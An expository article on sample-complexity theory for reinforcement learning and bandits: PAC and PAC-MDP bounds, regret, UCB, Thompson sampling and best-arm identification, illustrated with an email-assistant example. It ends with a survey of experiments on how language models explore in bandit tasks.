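# Sample complexity, PAC-MDP bounds and bandit theory for agents that learn, including agents that learn human preferences

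## What the bounds count: experience, mistakes and human answers

Sample-complexity theory is the branch of machine learning that studies how much data a learner needs before its results become reliable. In reinforcement learning, the learner is an agent, a program that acts, observes what follows, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The main results are upper and lower bounds. An upper bound is a proof that some algorithm needs at most a certain number of observations to act nearly as well as possible, and a lower bound is a proof that every algorithm needs at least a certain number. Leslie Valiant introduced the underlying standard, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, for classification problems in 1984, and from the 1990s researchers adapted it to agents whose actions determine what they observe.

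Reward can come from a game score, a meter or people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, developers train large language models on human judgements of the models' output. When people supply the reward, each observation takes up somebody's time, and a mistake made while learning may affect somebody too. It therefore matters what a bound counts, and published bounds with similar-looking formulas can count different things.

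### A small learning problem

Suppose a software assistant handles one person's email. For each message, it can draft a reply, summarise the thread or leave the message alone. The user keeps the result (reward 1) or discards it (reward 0). At any given time, the user is either rushed or relaxed. An unwanted draft takes time to read, so it makes a rushed user more likely to stay rushed.

The standard model of such a situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has S states (two here) and A actions (three here). Each pair of a state s and an action a has an average reward r(s,a) between 0 and 1, and a probability P(s′|s,a) that the next state will be s′. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy π is a rule for picking an action in each state, possibly at random. Its value V^π(s) is the expected total reward from state s on,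 and V*(s) is the value of the best policy.

The total reward over an endless future could be infinite. One usual remedy is to cut time into episodes of H steps, where H is the horizon. The other is to multiply a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The total then never exceeds 1/(1−γ), the discount horizon. With γ = 0.99 it is 100, so the agent in effect looks about 100 messages ahead.

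The best values satisfy an equation named after Richard Bellman:

V*(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ · Σ P(s′|s,a) V*(s′) ]

The quantity in brackets is the action value Q*(s,a), the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. An assistant that knew r and P could start from any guess at these values and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) shows that about ln(initial error/ε)/(1−γ) passes therefore reduce the error to ε, however many states there are. For γ = 0.99, reducing an error of 100 to 0.1 takes about 690 passes, which is trivial for a small MDP. The problem is hard because the assistant does not know r and P and has to learn by trying actions.

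Suppose the user kept seven of the first ten drafts and discarded the only summary. If the assistant exploits what it has learned, it will write only drafts from now on and never discover that the user likes summaries, even if this user would like nine in ten of them. If it explores by offering more summaries, it risks annoying a user who really does dislike them. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that a classifier doesn't have this trade-off. Its training examples come from outside, and its training ends before the test begins. An agent has no separate training phase, so the time it spends improving its policy is time it does not spend using it.

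### How many answers settle one number

Nearly every bound in the field rests on some version of one calculation. Let p be the true fraction of drafts that the user would keep, and let p̂ be the fraction kept among n independent trials. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits how far apart they can be:

P( |p̂ − p| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerable failure probability δ and solving for n gives n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). To estimate the approval rate within 0.1 at 95% confidence, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, so n = ln(40)/0.02 ≈ 184.4, and 185 answers are enough.

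In this formula, improving accuracy takes many more answers than improving confidence. Shrinking the error from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the count from 185 to 18,445, while shrinking the failure probability from one in twenty to one in a thousand raises it only to 381. Learning several numbers at once also adds relatively few answers per number. The probability that any of several estimates fails is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, so for the six state-action pairs of the email problem it is enough to replace δ with δ/6. That takes 275 answers per pair instead of 185, or 1,650 in all.

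Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the answers. If the user keeps 95% of drafts, the answers vary little, and a Bernstein inequality, which accounts for variance, reduces the number of answers needed from 185 to about 91. There is also a version for data that an agent gathers by choosing each trial based on the last. All of these inequalities assume a fixed p. If the user's tastes drift over the 185 answers, that assumption is false, and collecting more answers does not fix the problem.

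Authors usually state such results in shorthand. O(f) means "at most a constant times f", Ω(f) means "at least a constant times f", and Θ(f) means both. A tilde, as in Õ(f), means that the expression also omits logarithmic factors. Hoeffding's count is O(ln(1/δ)/ε²), or Õ(1/ε²). The shorthand shows how a count grows, but it leaves out constants, so it is a poor guide to the count's actual size.

### One good policy at the end

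The simplest guarantee covers the single policy that an algorithm outputs after learning. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC in this sense if, after a stated number of episodes N(ε, δ), it outputs a policy π̂ whose value from the usual starting point is within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, recommends such fixed-confidence guarantees for clinical trials and for policies learned from hospital records, where a good average is not enough to justify deployment.

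The definition doesn't count anything that happens before the handover, so the assistant may irritate its user on every one of the N trial runs and still satisfy it. Each trial must also start afresh, but an email assistant can't return its user to an earlier day. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, trace the reset requirement to early work by Claude-Nicolas Fiechter, who assumed trials of constant length from a fixed start state. They observe that the most natural learning problems offer no such reset.

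### Counting the bad steps

Kakade's definition does without resets. The agent follows one unbroken path, and at every time step t one asks how much discounted reward the algorithm can expect from the state s_t in which it now finds itself. The sample complexity of exploration is the number of time steps at which

V^{A_t}(s_t) < V*(s_t) − ε

where A_t stands for the algorithm as it is at time t, with everything it has learned and all the exploring it has yet to do. The comparison is with the best that anyone could do from s_t, not from the start of the run. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, call an algorithm PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1 − δ, this number stays below some polynomial in S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1−γ). Kakade had proved that such a bound need not grow with the length of the run: however long the agent goes on, the total of bad steps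 stays under the same ceiling.

A polynomial bound can still be very large. For R-MAX, an algorithm that assumes little-tried actions yield the maximum reward, Strehl and colleagues give a bound of order S²A/(ε³(1−γ)⁶). For the email assistant with γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the bound is twelve trillion steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. That is a worst-case figure, and Strehl and colleagues warn that such bounds can be far too conservative for MDPs encountered in practice.

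The definition also allows errors smaller than ε to continue forever, because they never count. With a discount horizon of 100, ε = 1 corresponds to a steady loss of 0.01 per step, so the assistant could permanently mishandle one message in a hundred that the best policy would have got right. Many PAC-MDP algorithms do keep making small errors like this, because they stop learning once they estimate that their policy is good enough.

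The definition also doesn't limit when the counted errors occur. Strehl and Littman argue that no definition could, because an agent may take arbitrarily long to reach some part of the state space and will have to make beginner's mistakes there. For example, the user might take a first business trip in year three. The definition doesn't limit the size of a counted error either. Each step is compared with the best the agent could do from its current state, so an assistant that deletes the whole archive and then does its best without one may be counted as making only one error. Finally, the agent has to act well on most steps, but it doesn't have to recognize or report when it has learned to do so.

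### Regret

Regret adds up losses instead of counting them. Over K episodes, with policy π^k in episode k starting from state s^k,

Regret(K) = Σ [ V*(s^k) − V^{π^k}(s^k) ]

Regret has no tolerance ε, so even small errors add to it in proportion to their size. The usual aim is regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes K, typically like √K, so that the average loss per episode falls to zero. Some bounds limit the expected regret, and others limit the regret with probability 1 − δ. An algorithm that plays a bad policy forever with probability δ can satisfy a bound of the second type even though its expected regret grows in proportion to K.

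The tilde can mislead most in regret bounds. For a bandit problem, which is an MDP with a single state, Chen and colleagues bound the expected regret of a standard algorithm over T rounds by 8√(AT · ln(T²/δ)). The shorthand for this is Õ(√(AT)), which suggests a regret of about 55 for three actions and 1,000 rounds. With δ = 0.05, the full formula gives about 1,800, more than the 1,000 points the agent would lose by failing completely in every round. The bound becomes informative only after about 3,700 rounds.

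A regret bound allows an agent to keep making large errors forever, as long as they become rarer. Suppose an assistant does the worst thing possible on messages 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and behaves perfectly on all the others. After 10,000 messages it has made 100 blunders. Its regret after T messages is about √T, which is generally the best rate the theory can offer. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) makes the same point about medical treatment. A few severe complications can add up to the same regret as many mild side effects, and an algorithm with optimal regret may still give the worst treatment to infinitely many patients.

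Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee both a finite number of bad steps and slowly growing expected regret, even for bandits with two options. Suppose an assistant offers either a draft or a summary with each message, and the user keeps 60% of drafts. The user keeps 50% of summaries in world one and 70% in world two. Suppose also that in world one the assistant has some positive probability β of offering at most N summaries ever. Each summary's outcome is at most 1/0.6 times as probable in world one as in world two, so the assistant has probability at least β · 0.6^N of offering at most N summaries in world two as well. This probability may be tiny, but it is positive, and in those histories the assistant permanently abandons the better option and loses an average of 0.1 per message from then on. Expected regret in world two therefore grows in proportion to time. The assistant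 can avoid this only by continuing to offer summaries forever in world one too, which means making infinitely many errors there.

### Every level of error at once

The impossibility concerns expected regret. A single definition can cover nearly everything if the guarantee only has to hold with high probability. Let N_ε be the number of episodes, over the whole run, in which the agent's policy is more than ε worse than optimal. An ordinary PAC bound limits N_ε for one ε fixed in advance. An algorithm is uniform-PAC if, with probability at least 1 − δ, N_ε stays below a polynomial in S, A, H, 1/ε and log(1/δ) for all ε > 0 simultaneously. This excludes the assistant that errs on square-numbered episodes, because it makes infinitely many errors of one size, and the one that stays slightly wrong forever, because its error exceeds some smaller ε in infinitely many episodes. A uniform-PAC agent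 converges to optimal behaviour with probability at least 1 − δ.

It also has low regret. The sum of all losses over T episodes equals the area under the curve of N_ε plotted against ε, where N_ε can be at most T. If N_ε ≤ C/ε² for every ε, the areas below and above ε = √(C/T) are each at most √(CT), so regret is at most 2√(CT), the usual √T rate. An ordinary PAC bound gives a much weaker regret bound. The agent may lose up to H in each of its C/ε² bad episodes and up to ε in every other one, for a total of about CH/ε² + εT. Even with the best ε for a given T, this total is of order T^(2/3).

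Dann and colleagues also built an algorithm, UBEV, that meets the definition. Earlier algorithms with good regret used margins of error that scale as √(log T/n), where n is the number of times the agent has tried an action and T is the number of episodes. Because log T keeps growing, the margin for an action widens while the agent leaves it untried, so the agent keeps returning to it. UBEV's margins scale as √(log log n/n). They hold for all n at once and do not depend on T, so the agent can permanently drop a bad action.

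The definition applies to episodes and bandits but leaves open the case of one endless run. It also makes the number of large errors finite without limiting how late they can occur. *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes bounding the error in every round t by a function that shrinks as t grows, at a rate of 1/√t at best. Algorithms that permanently eliminate options can achieve this rate, but the paper shows that optimistic algorithms, which favour options that might still turn out well, cannot.

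### From low regret to a single policy

An agent with low regret has deployed many different policies, and its developer may want just one. The standard conversion is to pick one of the K deployed policies uniformly at random. The expected shortfall of the chosen policy is the average shortfall of all of them, which is E[Regret(K)]/K. A shortfall is never negative, so Markov's inequality applies (a non-negative quantity exceeds ε with probability at most its mean divided by ε):

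P( shortfall > ε ) ≤ E[Regret(K)] / (Kε)

If expected regret is at most C√K, the right-hand side is C/(ε√K), which falls to δ when K = C²/(ε²δ²). For an algorithm with regret of order √(SAH³K), about SAH³/(ε²δ²) episodes are therefore enough. Chen and colleagues state the result as SAH³/ε² up to logarithmic factors, because they choose δ large enough for those factors to absorb 1/δ².

At δ = 0.001, the factor 1/δ² is a million, whereas Hoeffding's inequality suggests a factor of roughly ln(1/δ), or about 7. *Optimistic Q-learning for average reward and episodic reinforcement learning* (2024) describes a way to reduce the number of episodes. It runs the algorithm just long enough that a randomly drawn policy is good with probability 2/3, repeats this 3·log(1/δ) times, estimates the value of each resulting policy, and keeps the best. At δ = 0.001 that takes 21 runs. Each run has a failure probability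 of 1/3 and so a factor of 9, which makes the total factor 189, not counting the episodes used to estimate the policies' values.

The conversion works only with worst-case regret bounds. Some algorithms have much lower regret on easy problems, but *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cautions against using those better bounds in the same formula. The required K would then depend on how easy the problem is, which the agent does not know when it has to decide whether to stop.

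### Where the data come from

The amount of experience an agent needs depends on its access to the environment. The agent has the most access with a generative model, which is a simulator that lets it choose any state and action and see a random outcome, as often as it likes. In online learning, the agent experiences one continuous sequence of events or a series of episodes, and can reach a state only through its actions. In offline learning, it receives a fixed dataset collected by another policy and cannot add to it. Kakade also studied a case between the generative model and online learning, in which the agent can restart from a fixed distribution of states but cannot choose a particular one.

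These settings differ in coverage, meaning how well the data include the situations that a good policy would visit. With a simulator, the learner can get coverage on demand. Online, it has to explore to get coverage. Offline, it is limited to the coverage in the existing data. If the old email assistant never summarised a thread, a million logged messages contain no information about whether the user would have liked a summary. Steier notes that when the data completely lack what the target policy needs, the simplicity of the problem cannot make up for it without further assumptions.

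Which guarantee makes sense also depends on the setting. Errors in a simulator hurt nobody, and errors in an old log have already happened, so in both cases the natural guarantee is one good policy at the end. Regret and counts of bad steps suit live interaction. Data from real users is always live or logged, because nobody can repeatedly put a person in a chosen mood. A simulated user can stand in, but any inaccuracies in the simulation then affect what the agent learns.

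### Steps, answers and mistakes

For the email assistant at work, each message counts as one step in the environment and one reaction from the user, and also as one mistake if the help was unwanted. In general, these three counts are separate. Most of the theory has no need to distinguish them because it assumes that the agent observes rewards without having to ask for them. Chen and colleagues assume that the reward function is already known and the agent has only the transitions to learn. They remark that this simplification barely changes the results, but it changes them considerably when the agent can learn about the reward only by asking a person.

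*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2020) gives separate bounds on human comparisons and environment steps for an agent that never sees a reward and is only told which of two trajectories a person prefers. Under its assumptions about how consistent those preferences are, the agent needs on the order of HS²A/ε² comparisons. It needs H times as many environment steps, plus a further S⁴AH³/ε steps to learn how to reach the various states, during which it requests no comparisons. With two states (S), three actions (A), episodes of ten steps (H) and ε = 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds come to 120 comparisons and about 49,000 steps.

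In *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the agent collects all its trajectories before asking for any human feedback. The number of human answers it needs then depends on how complicated the reward function is, not on how complicated the world's dynamics are. This suits the common case in which computing time is cheap and annotators are expensive. Elapsed time can also matter. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) have the agent choose its comparisons in batches so that several people can answer at the same time.

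An agent can also use human answers to avoid mistakes. An assistant that asks "shall I draft a reply?" before drafting uses one answer to avoid the risk of one unwanted draft. Asking gains little for an unimportant email, because the question interrupts the user about as much as the draft would have. It may be well worth doing for a message that the assistant cannot unsend.

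## Bandits: the cost of finding the best option

A bandit is an MDP with a single state. Theorists call its options arms, after "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. In each of T rounds, the agent pulls one arm and receives a noisy reward, but doesn't learn what reward the other arms would have given. The email assistant's problem becomes a bandit if one ignores the user's mood, so that every message presents the same three arms: draft, summarise or leave alone. In variants of the model, the agent sees only a comparison between two arms (dueling bandits), the arms' rewards depend on shared features (linear bandits), or some rewards may be corrupted (robust bandits). The basic version is simple enough that theorists know quite precisely how many times an agent must pull inferior arms.

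### The upper confidence bound algorithm

The simplest rule, Greedy, tries every arm once and from then on pulls the arm with the best average so far. One unlucky first reward can therefore rule out the best arm for good. The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm avoids this by adding a bonus for uncertainty to each average. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins introduced the idea in 1985. Chen and colleagues analyse a version for rewards with Gaussian noise of variance 1. Writing L for ln(T²/δ), it repeats four steps:

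1. Estimate: for each arm a, compute the average reward r̄(a) over its N(a) pulls so far.
2. Bonus: add √(2L/N(a)) to that average.
3. Choice: pull the arm with the highest total. An arm with no pulls has an infinite bonus, so the algorithm begins by trying every arm once.
4. Update: record the reward, increase that arm's N(a) by one and recompute its average.

The bonus is a margin of error. With probability at least 1 − δ/T², the total lies above the arm's true mean, so the algorithm treats each arm as if it were about as good as the data allow. An arm can have a high total because its rewards are high or because the agent has rarely tried it, and pulling it shows which. If the rewards are low, the average stays low while the bonus shrinks, and another arm then has the highest total.

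For the email assistant, each reward is 0 or 1. Such rewards vary less than unit-variance noise, so Hoeffding's inequality allows a bonus half as large, √(L/(2N)). With T = 10,000 messages and δ = 0.05, L is about 21.4. This example leaves out the option of ignoring the message. If the user has kept seven of ten drafts and discarded the only summary, the average reward plus bonus is 0.70 + 1.03 = 1.73 for drafts and 0 + 3.27 = 3.27 for summaries. The assistant offers another summary, which Greedy would never do. If the user discards three more summaries, their total falls to 1.64 and the assistant goes back to drafts.

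### How many pulls a bad arm gets

Suppose arm a is worse than the best arm by a gap Δ, so that its true mean is r* − Δ. Suppose also, for now, that no average ever strays from the true mean by more than its bonus. The total for arm a is then at most its true mean plus twice its bonus, while the total for the best arm is at least r*. Once the bonus for arm a falls below Δ/2, its total is below

(r* − Δ) + 2 · Δ/2 = r*

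and the algorithm stops pulling it. Solving √(2L/N) < Δ/2 for N gives N > 8L/Δ². A bad arm therefore gets about 8 · ln(T²/δ)/Δ² pulls at most.

The margins can also fail. For a given number of pulls, the average of arm a is too high with probability at most δ/T², and the average of the best arm is too low with the same probability. There are at most T possible numbers of pulls for each arm, so the probability of any failure is at most 2δ/T. Even then, the algorithm pulls arm a at most T times, so failures add at most 2δ to the expected number of pulls. This is why the logarithm contains T² instead of T. Chen and colleagues give the full bound on expected pulls as 8L/Δ² + 2.

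With T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 685 wasted pulls for a gap of 0.5 and about 17,000 for a gap of 0.1. The second figure is more than T, so the bound is uninformative for that gap unless the run lasts more than about 18,100 rounds. For kept-or-discarded rewards, the smaller bonus divides both bounds by four, to about 171 and 4,300 at T = 10,000.

### From wasted pulls to regret

Each pull of a bad arm costs its gap, so expected regret is the sum of Δ(a) times the expected number of pulls over all the arms. Multiplying 8L/Δ² by Δ leaves 8L/Δ, which gives the gap-dependent bound:

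E[Regret(T)] ≤ Σ [ 8L/Δ(a) + 2Δ(a) ]

The sum covers only the inferior arms. The bound grows as the gap shrinks, even though confusing two nearly equal arms does little harm. With two arms and T = 10,000, it compares as follows with the regret from pulling the wrong arm every time (the table leaves out the small added terms):

| Gap | Bound on wasted pulls | Bound on regret | Regret if every pull is wrong |
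|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 685 | 343 | 5,000 |
| 0.2 | 4,283 | 857 | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 17,133 | 1,713 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 68,532 | 3,427 | 500 |

Regret can't exceed the value in either of the last two columns. The smaller of the two values is largest where they cross, at a gap of √(8L/T), or about 0.13, where both equal √(8LT), or about 1,309. The bound is lower at larger gaps because they are easier to detect, and at smaller gaps because each wrong choice adds less regret.

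The same reasoning gives a worst-case bound for any number of arms. Arms with gaps above a threshold Δ₀ each add at most about 8L/Δ₀ to the regret, and all the arms with smaller gaps together add at most TΔ₀. Setting Δ₀ = √(4AL/T) gives the bound of 8√(ATL) quoted earlier, whatever the gaps are. The agent does not need to know the gaps or the threshold, which appears only in the proof. Chen and colleagues note that no algorithm can beat the rate √(AT) in the worst case, and that refined algorithms remove the logarithmic factor.

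### What no algorithm can avoid

Lai and Robbins also proved that every good algorithm must keep pulling bad arms. Their theorem covers algorithms that are consistent, meaning that in every problem of the given class, expected regret grows more slowly than any power of T. This condition excludes rules such as "always draft", which waste nothing when drafts happen to be best and fail completely otherwise. For a consistent algorithm and any inferior arm a,

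lim inf E[N_T(a)] / ln T ≥ 1/D(a) as T → ∞

Here N_T(a) is the number of pulls of arm a in T rounds. D(a) is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence one pull of arm a provides, on average, against arm a being the best. With unit-variance Gaussian noise, D(a) = Δ²/2, so the arm needs about 2 · ln T/Δ² pulls in the long run. The UCB bound has the same form but is about eight times as large for long runs. At T = 10,000 and a gap of Δ = 0.5, the Lai–Robbins expression is about 74, against 685 for UCB. The Lai–Robbins expression describes the limit of long runs, so it is only a guide at any fixed T.

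The proof uses a change of measure, which converts probabilities in one possible world into probabilities in another. Suppose in world one the user keeps 90% of summaries and 70% of drafts. World two is identical except that the user keeps slightly more than 90% of drafts, so only drafts can help the assistant tell the worlds apart. In world two, a consistent assistant must offer drafts almost all the time, so the probability that it offers only a few among T messages must be close to 1/T. In world one, it must offer few drafts with probability close to 1. But a typical record containing n drafts is only about e^(nD) times as probable in world one as in world two. This factor must be about T to bring a probability near 1 down to about 1/T, so n must be at least about (ln T)/D. In this example D is about 0.154, so for 10,000 messages the assistant needs roughly 60 drafts.

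Dann and colleagues' argument about finite mistakes works the same way, but uses a cruder limit on how much one outcome can change the odds. The KL-UCB algorithm replaces Hoeffding's margin with one based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and for 0/1 rewards it attains the Lai–Robbins bound exactly in the limit.

### Thompson sampling

In 1933, William Thompson proposed a different way to explore. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each arm's mean, draws one value from each distribution, pulls the arm with the highest draw, and updates that arm's distribution with the result. An arm with few pulls has a wide distribution and sometimes produces a high draw, so the agent keeps trying it. As results accumulate, the distributions narrow and the best arm has the highest draw nearly every time.

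For 0/1 rewards and no initial opinion, the distribution is Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures). After seven kept drafts out of ten and one discarded summary, this gives Beta(8, 4) for drafts and Beta(1, 2) for summaries. The draw for summaries exceeds the draw for drafts with probability 20/156, so the assistant has about a 13% chance of offering a summary with the next message. UCB would offer one with certainty. Thompson sampling also attains the Lai–Robbins bound for 0/1 rewards.

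Whether an algorithm is randomised affects how one counts its mistakes. Sukenik and Merlis (2026), in *Expected Sample Complexity in Multi-Armed Bandits*, point out that Dann and colleagues' impossibility proof assumes deterministic algorithms. Suppose an assistant offers the worse option with probability 1/t in round t. The expected number of times it offers that option is infinite, because the sum of 1/t grows without limit. But its expected loss in round t is only Δ/t, so its policy is eventually within ε of optimal and stays there. If one counts only the rounds in which the policy is not within ε of optimal, a randomised algorithm can have both slowly growing expected regret and a finite number of bad rounds. Sukenik and Merlis bound the expected number of bad rounds for Thompson sampling at every ε, and prove that no deterministic algorithm has such a guarantee on all 0/1 bandits. This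 advantage depends on judging the policy rather than the outcome, and a user who receives the worse option does not benefit from its having been unlikely.

### Finding the best arm instead of earning from it

In best-arm identification, the agent experiments and then names one arm, and it is judged only on that arm. This suits a trial before a product launch better than it suits an assistant already at work. The agent may have to reach a fixed level of confidence with as few pulls as possible, or make the best choice it can after a fixed number of pulls. In both cases it must name an arm, whereas an agent can have a low sample complexity of exploration without ever doing so.

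The obvious method is to try every arm equally often. To find an arm within 0.1 of the best out of three, with 95% confidence and 0/1 rewards, 958 pulls of each arm are enough, by Hoeffding's inequality. For A arms, tolerance ε and failure probability δ, the total number of pulls grows like A · ln(A/δ)/ε². In 2002, Eyal Even-Dar, Shie Mannor and Yishay Mansour removed the extra logarithm of A with an algorithm that repeatedly samples the remaining arms, discards the worse half and tightens its accuracy. In 2004, Mannor and John Tsitsiklis proved that no algorithm can improve on the resulting A · ln(1/δ)/ε² by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

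An algorithm with very low regret is a poor choice for identifying the best arm, because it stops gathering evidence about the arms it believes to be worse. For the user who keeps 90% of summaries and 70% of drafts, an assistant at the Lai–Robbins level offers about 60 drafts in 10,000 messages, for a regret of 12. By the change-of-measure argument, such a record would still occur with probability about one in 10,000 if drafts were the better option. Splitting just 1,000 messages equally between the two gives a regret of 100, but the probability of picking the wrong one is then at most about two in a billion.

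### Language models as bandit players

A bandit is also a convenient test of how a language model explores. The experimenter sets the true means, so they can calculate the model's regret exactly and compare it with UCB's. The prompt contains a description of the problem and the history of the model's pulls, and the model outputs its next choice. Its weights do not change, so it can learn only from the prompt.

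Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, ran an influential early test on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Their main problem had five arms, one paying 1 with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. An easier one had four arms and a gap of 0.5. They combined five two-way choices into 32 prompts:

- pressing coloured buttons or showing advertisements;
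- a hint about the need to explore, or no hint;
- the raw history, or a count and an average for each arm;
- an answer that names one arm, or one that gives probabilities for all of them;
- reasoning before the answer, or the answer alone.

Most runs lasted 100 rounds, with 10 or 20 repeats per setting. Total reward is not very informative at that length. The Lai–Robbins expression for the five-armed problem gives about 57 pulls for each of the four worse arms, or well over 200 in all, so even an excellent algorithm would still be trying to identify the best arm after 100 rounds.

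Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore looked for two signs of failure that appear earlier. In a suffix failure, the model never picks the best arm again after some point in the run. In a uniform-like failure, it keeps choosing all the arms almost equally often. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 never chose the best arm in the second half of 50% of its runs, compared with 48% for Greedy and 2% for UCB. But its median reward was higher than UCB's, because the runs that settled early on the best arm did very well. In a longer experiment of 500 rounds, over 60% of the runs failed and the average reward fell far behind. Asking GPT-4 for probabilities prevented suffix failures but led to uniform-like ones.

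The only combination that worked was GPT-4 with the hint, the summarised history and an instruction to reason first. Over 200 rounds, it had suffix failures in 3% of runs, and replacing the summary with the raw history raised this to 12%. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw the result as a success but also a limitation, because in a more complicated problem somebody would first have to work out what to put in the summary.

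### Reading the evidence and gathering it

Language models struggled in 2024 partly because of arithmetic. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) gave models a finished history of five arms and asked only which had the highest average, so the task involved no exploration. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often answered wrongly, especially when the history was long or the averages were close. GPT-5-mini answered every question correctly. The newer models were still weak when the best arm depended on a set of numbers that changed from round to round, and even GPT-5.2 did worse than a simple linear regression on this task.

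Extended reasoning has improved how language models use evidence more than how they choose what evidence to gather. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, measured the two separately with a small best-arm problem. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the other three 50%, and the player gets between 2 and 15 presses before naming the odd one out. Some buttons are temporarily unavailable in each round. An optimal player succeeds in 67.8% of games, while people and the best model tested, GPT-5 mini, both succeeded in about 61%. In the eight models tested both with and without extended reasoning, reasoning reduced the losses from misreading the evidence by 10.9 percentage points and the losses from pressing uninformative buttons by 3.0. Several models read the evidence at least as well as people did, but all of them chose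 their presses less well, and the difference was significant in every condition but one.

Models may also describe exploration without doing it. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that reasoning models mentioned exploring in 92% of their traces, but the strength of the intention to explore expressed in a trace was not correlated with how rare or novel the chosen experiments were. The correlation became positive when the models had a tool that estimated uncertainty. Such a tool supplies the quantity that UCB calculates in its bonus step.

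### Regret against UCB

Direct comparisons of regret are available mainly for smaller models. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) ran Llama-3.1 8B for 500 rounds on a 0/1 bandit. The reported figures imply a gap of 0.2, so choosing wrongly in every round would give a regret of 100. UCB's regret was 17.6, Thompson sampling's was 25.7 and Greedy's was 48.5. The language model's was 90.0 at temperature zero, where it always gives its most probable answer. It picked the best arm in 10% of rounds, as one would expect if it settled on an arm at once and was right in 2 of its 20 runs. The 0/1 version of the pull bound is cautious compared with UCB's 17.6, since it allows a regret of 154 for a single inferior arm, which is more than the maximum possible regret of 100.

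Raising the temperature to 1.5 reduced the model's regret to 34.6 but also produced more invalid answers. Temperature adds randomness to each word, and a differently worded answer may still name the same arm. *DORA Explorer* is named after a method that has the model propose several different actions, scores them by the probability the model assigns to each, and then draws one at random, with less randomness as the run goes on. This reduced regret to 28.7, close to Thompson sampling, without any training. The improvement came from an exploration schedule imposed by the experimenters, who knew the length of the run in advance.

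Simple instructions also help. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) found that explicitly telling a model to explore lowered its regret on bandits with three and five arms. Without the instruction, models often committed early to a bad arm. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) compares training models to imitate UCB's choices with reinforcement learning, and reports that both improved play. It also raises the question of whether lower average regret means that a model has learned a robust way to explore. There is good reason to doubt this, because in 2024 GPT-4 had a high median reward over 100 rounds even though half of its runs failed.

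UCB chooses arms using only their past rewards, whereas a language model also reads their names. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, tested Qwen3-32B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on three arms with rewards of 75, 50 and 25. They measured regret on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means choosing the worst arm every time. In the version without noise, UCB1, a standard form of UCB, scored 0.15, which is the regret from trying each arm once in a run of ten rounds. With random strings as names, Qwen and Gemini scored about the same as UCB1, and OLMo scored between 0.29 and 0.47. When the worst arm was named "Highest" and the best arm "Lowest", Gemini's regret stayed between 0.17 and 0.27, but Qwen's and OLMo's rose to between 0.71 and 1.00. Trying each arm once would have shown that the names were misleading. Negative rewards led to much more exploration than positive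 ones, although adding a constant to every reward does not change which arm is best.

Seeing what other agents have found can also reduce exploration. Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, put ten agents on a 25-armed bandit for 100 rounds and let each agent look at another's latest choice and reward. A version of UCB that also chooses whom to watch earned about 26 points more per run than UCB working alone. Being able to look at others hardly changed the total rewards of Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, and it lowered those of GPT-OSS-20B by 21%. The arms that GPT-OSS agents copied were nearly always better than those they had found themselves. But with all the agents copying, the group tried far fewer arms and had fewer discoveries to share. Some agents also used so many tokens deciding whether to look that they had none left to make a choice.

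### More arms than pulls

With only a few arms, a model that can run code could execute UCB, so these tests measure its unaided judgement. UCB doesn't help when there are more arms than rounds, because it starts by trying every arm once. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) describes a test of this kind based on laboratory work. An agent has 60 noisy measurements to search 160,000 possible proteins, only 7% of which work at all, and then names one. This is best-arm identification with a fixed budget, and the agent can use each measurement to test a new candidate or repeat an old one.

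On a computer-generated problem where the best candidate scores 8.76, each of the five models tested made final choices that averaged between 7.62 and 7.76. A simple script that mostly tries small changes to its current best candidate, and occasionally re-tests that candidate, averaged 7.87. The script used 24% of its measurements for repeats. Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used between 75% and 94%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used 14% and often chose a candidate it had measured only once. The comparison somewhat favours the script because the experimenters chose its repeat rate after seeing which rate worked best. GPT-6.1 Sol, which used 44%, did better than the script on data from a real protein, averaging 6.36 against 6.09, although that lead is uncertain.

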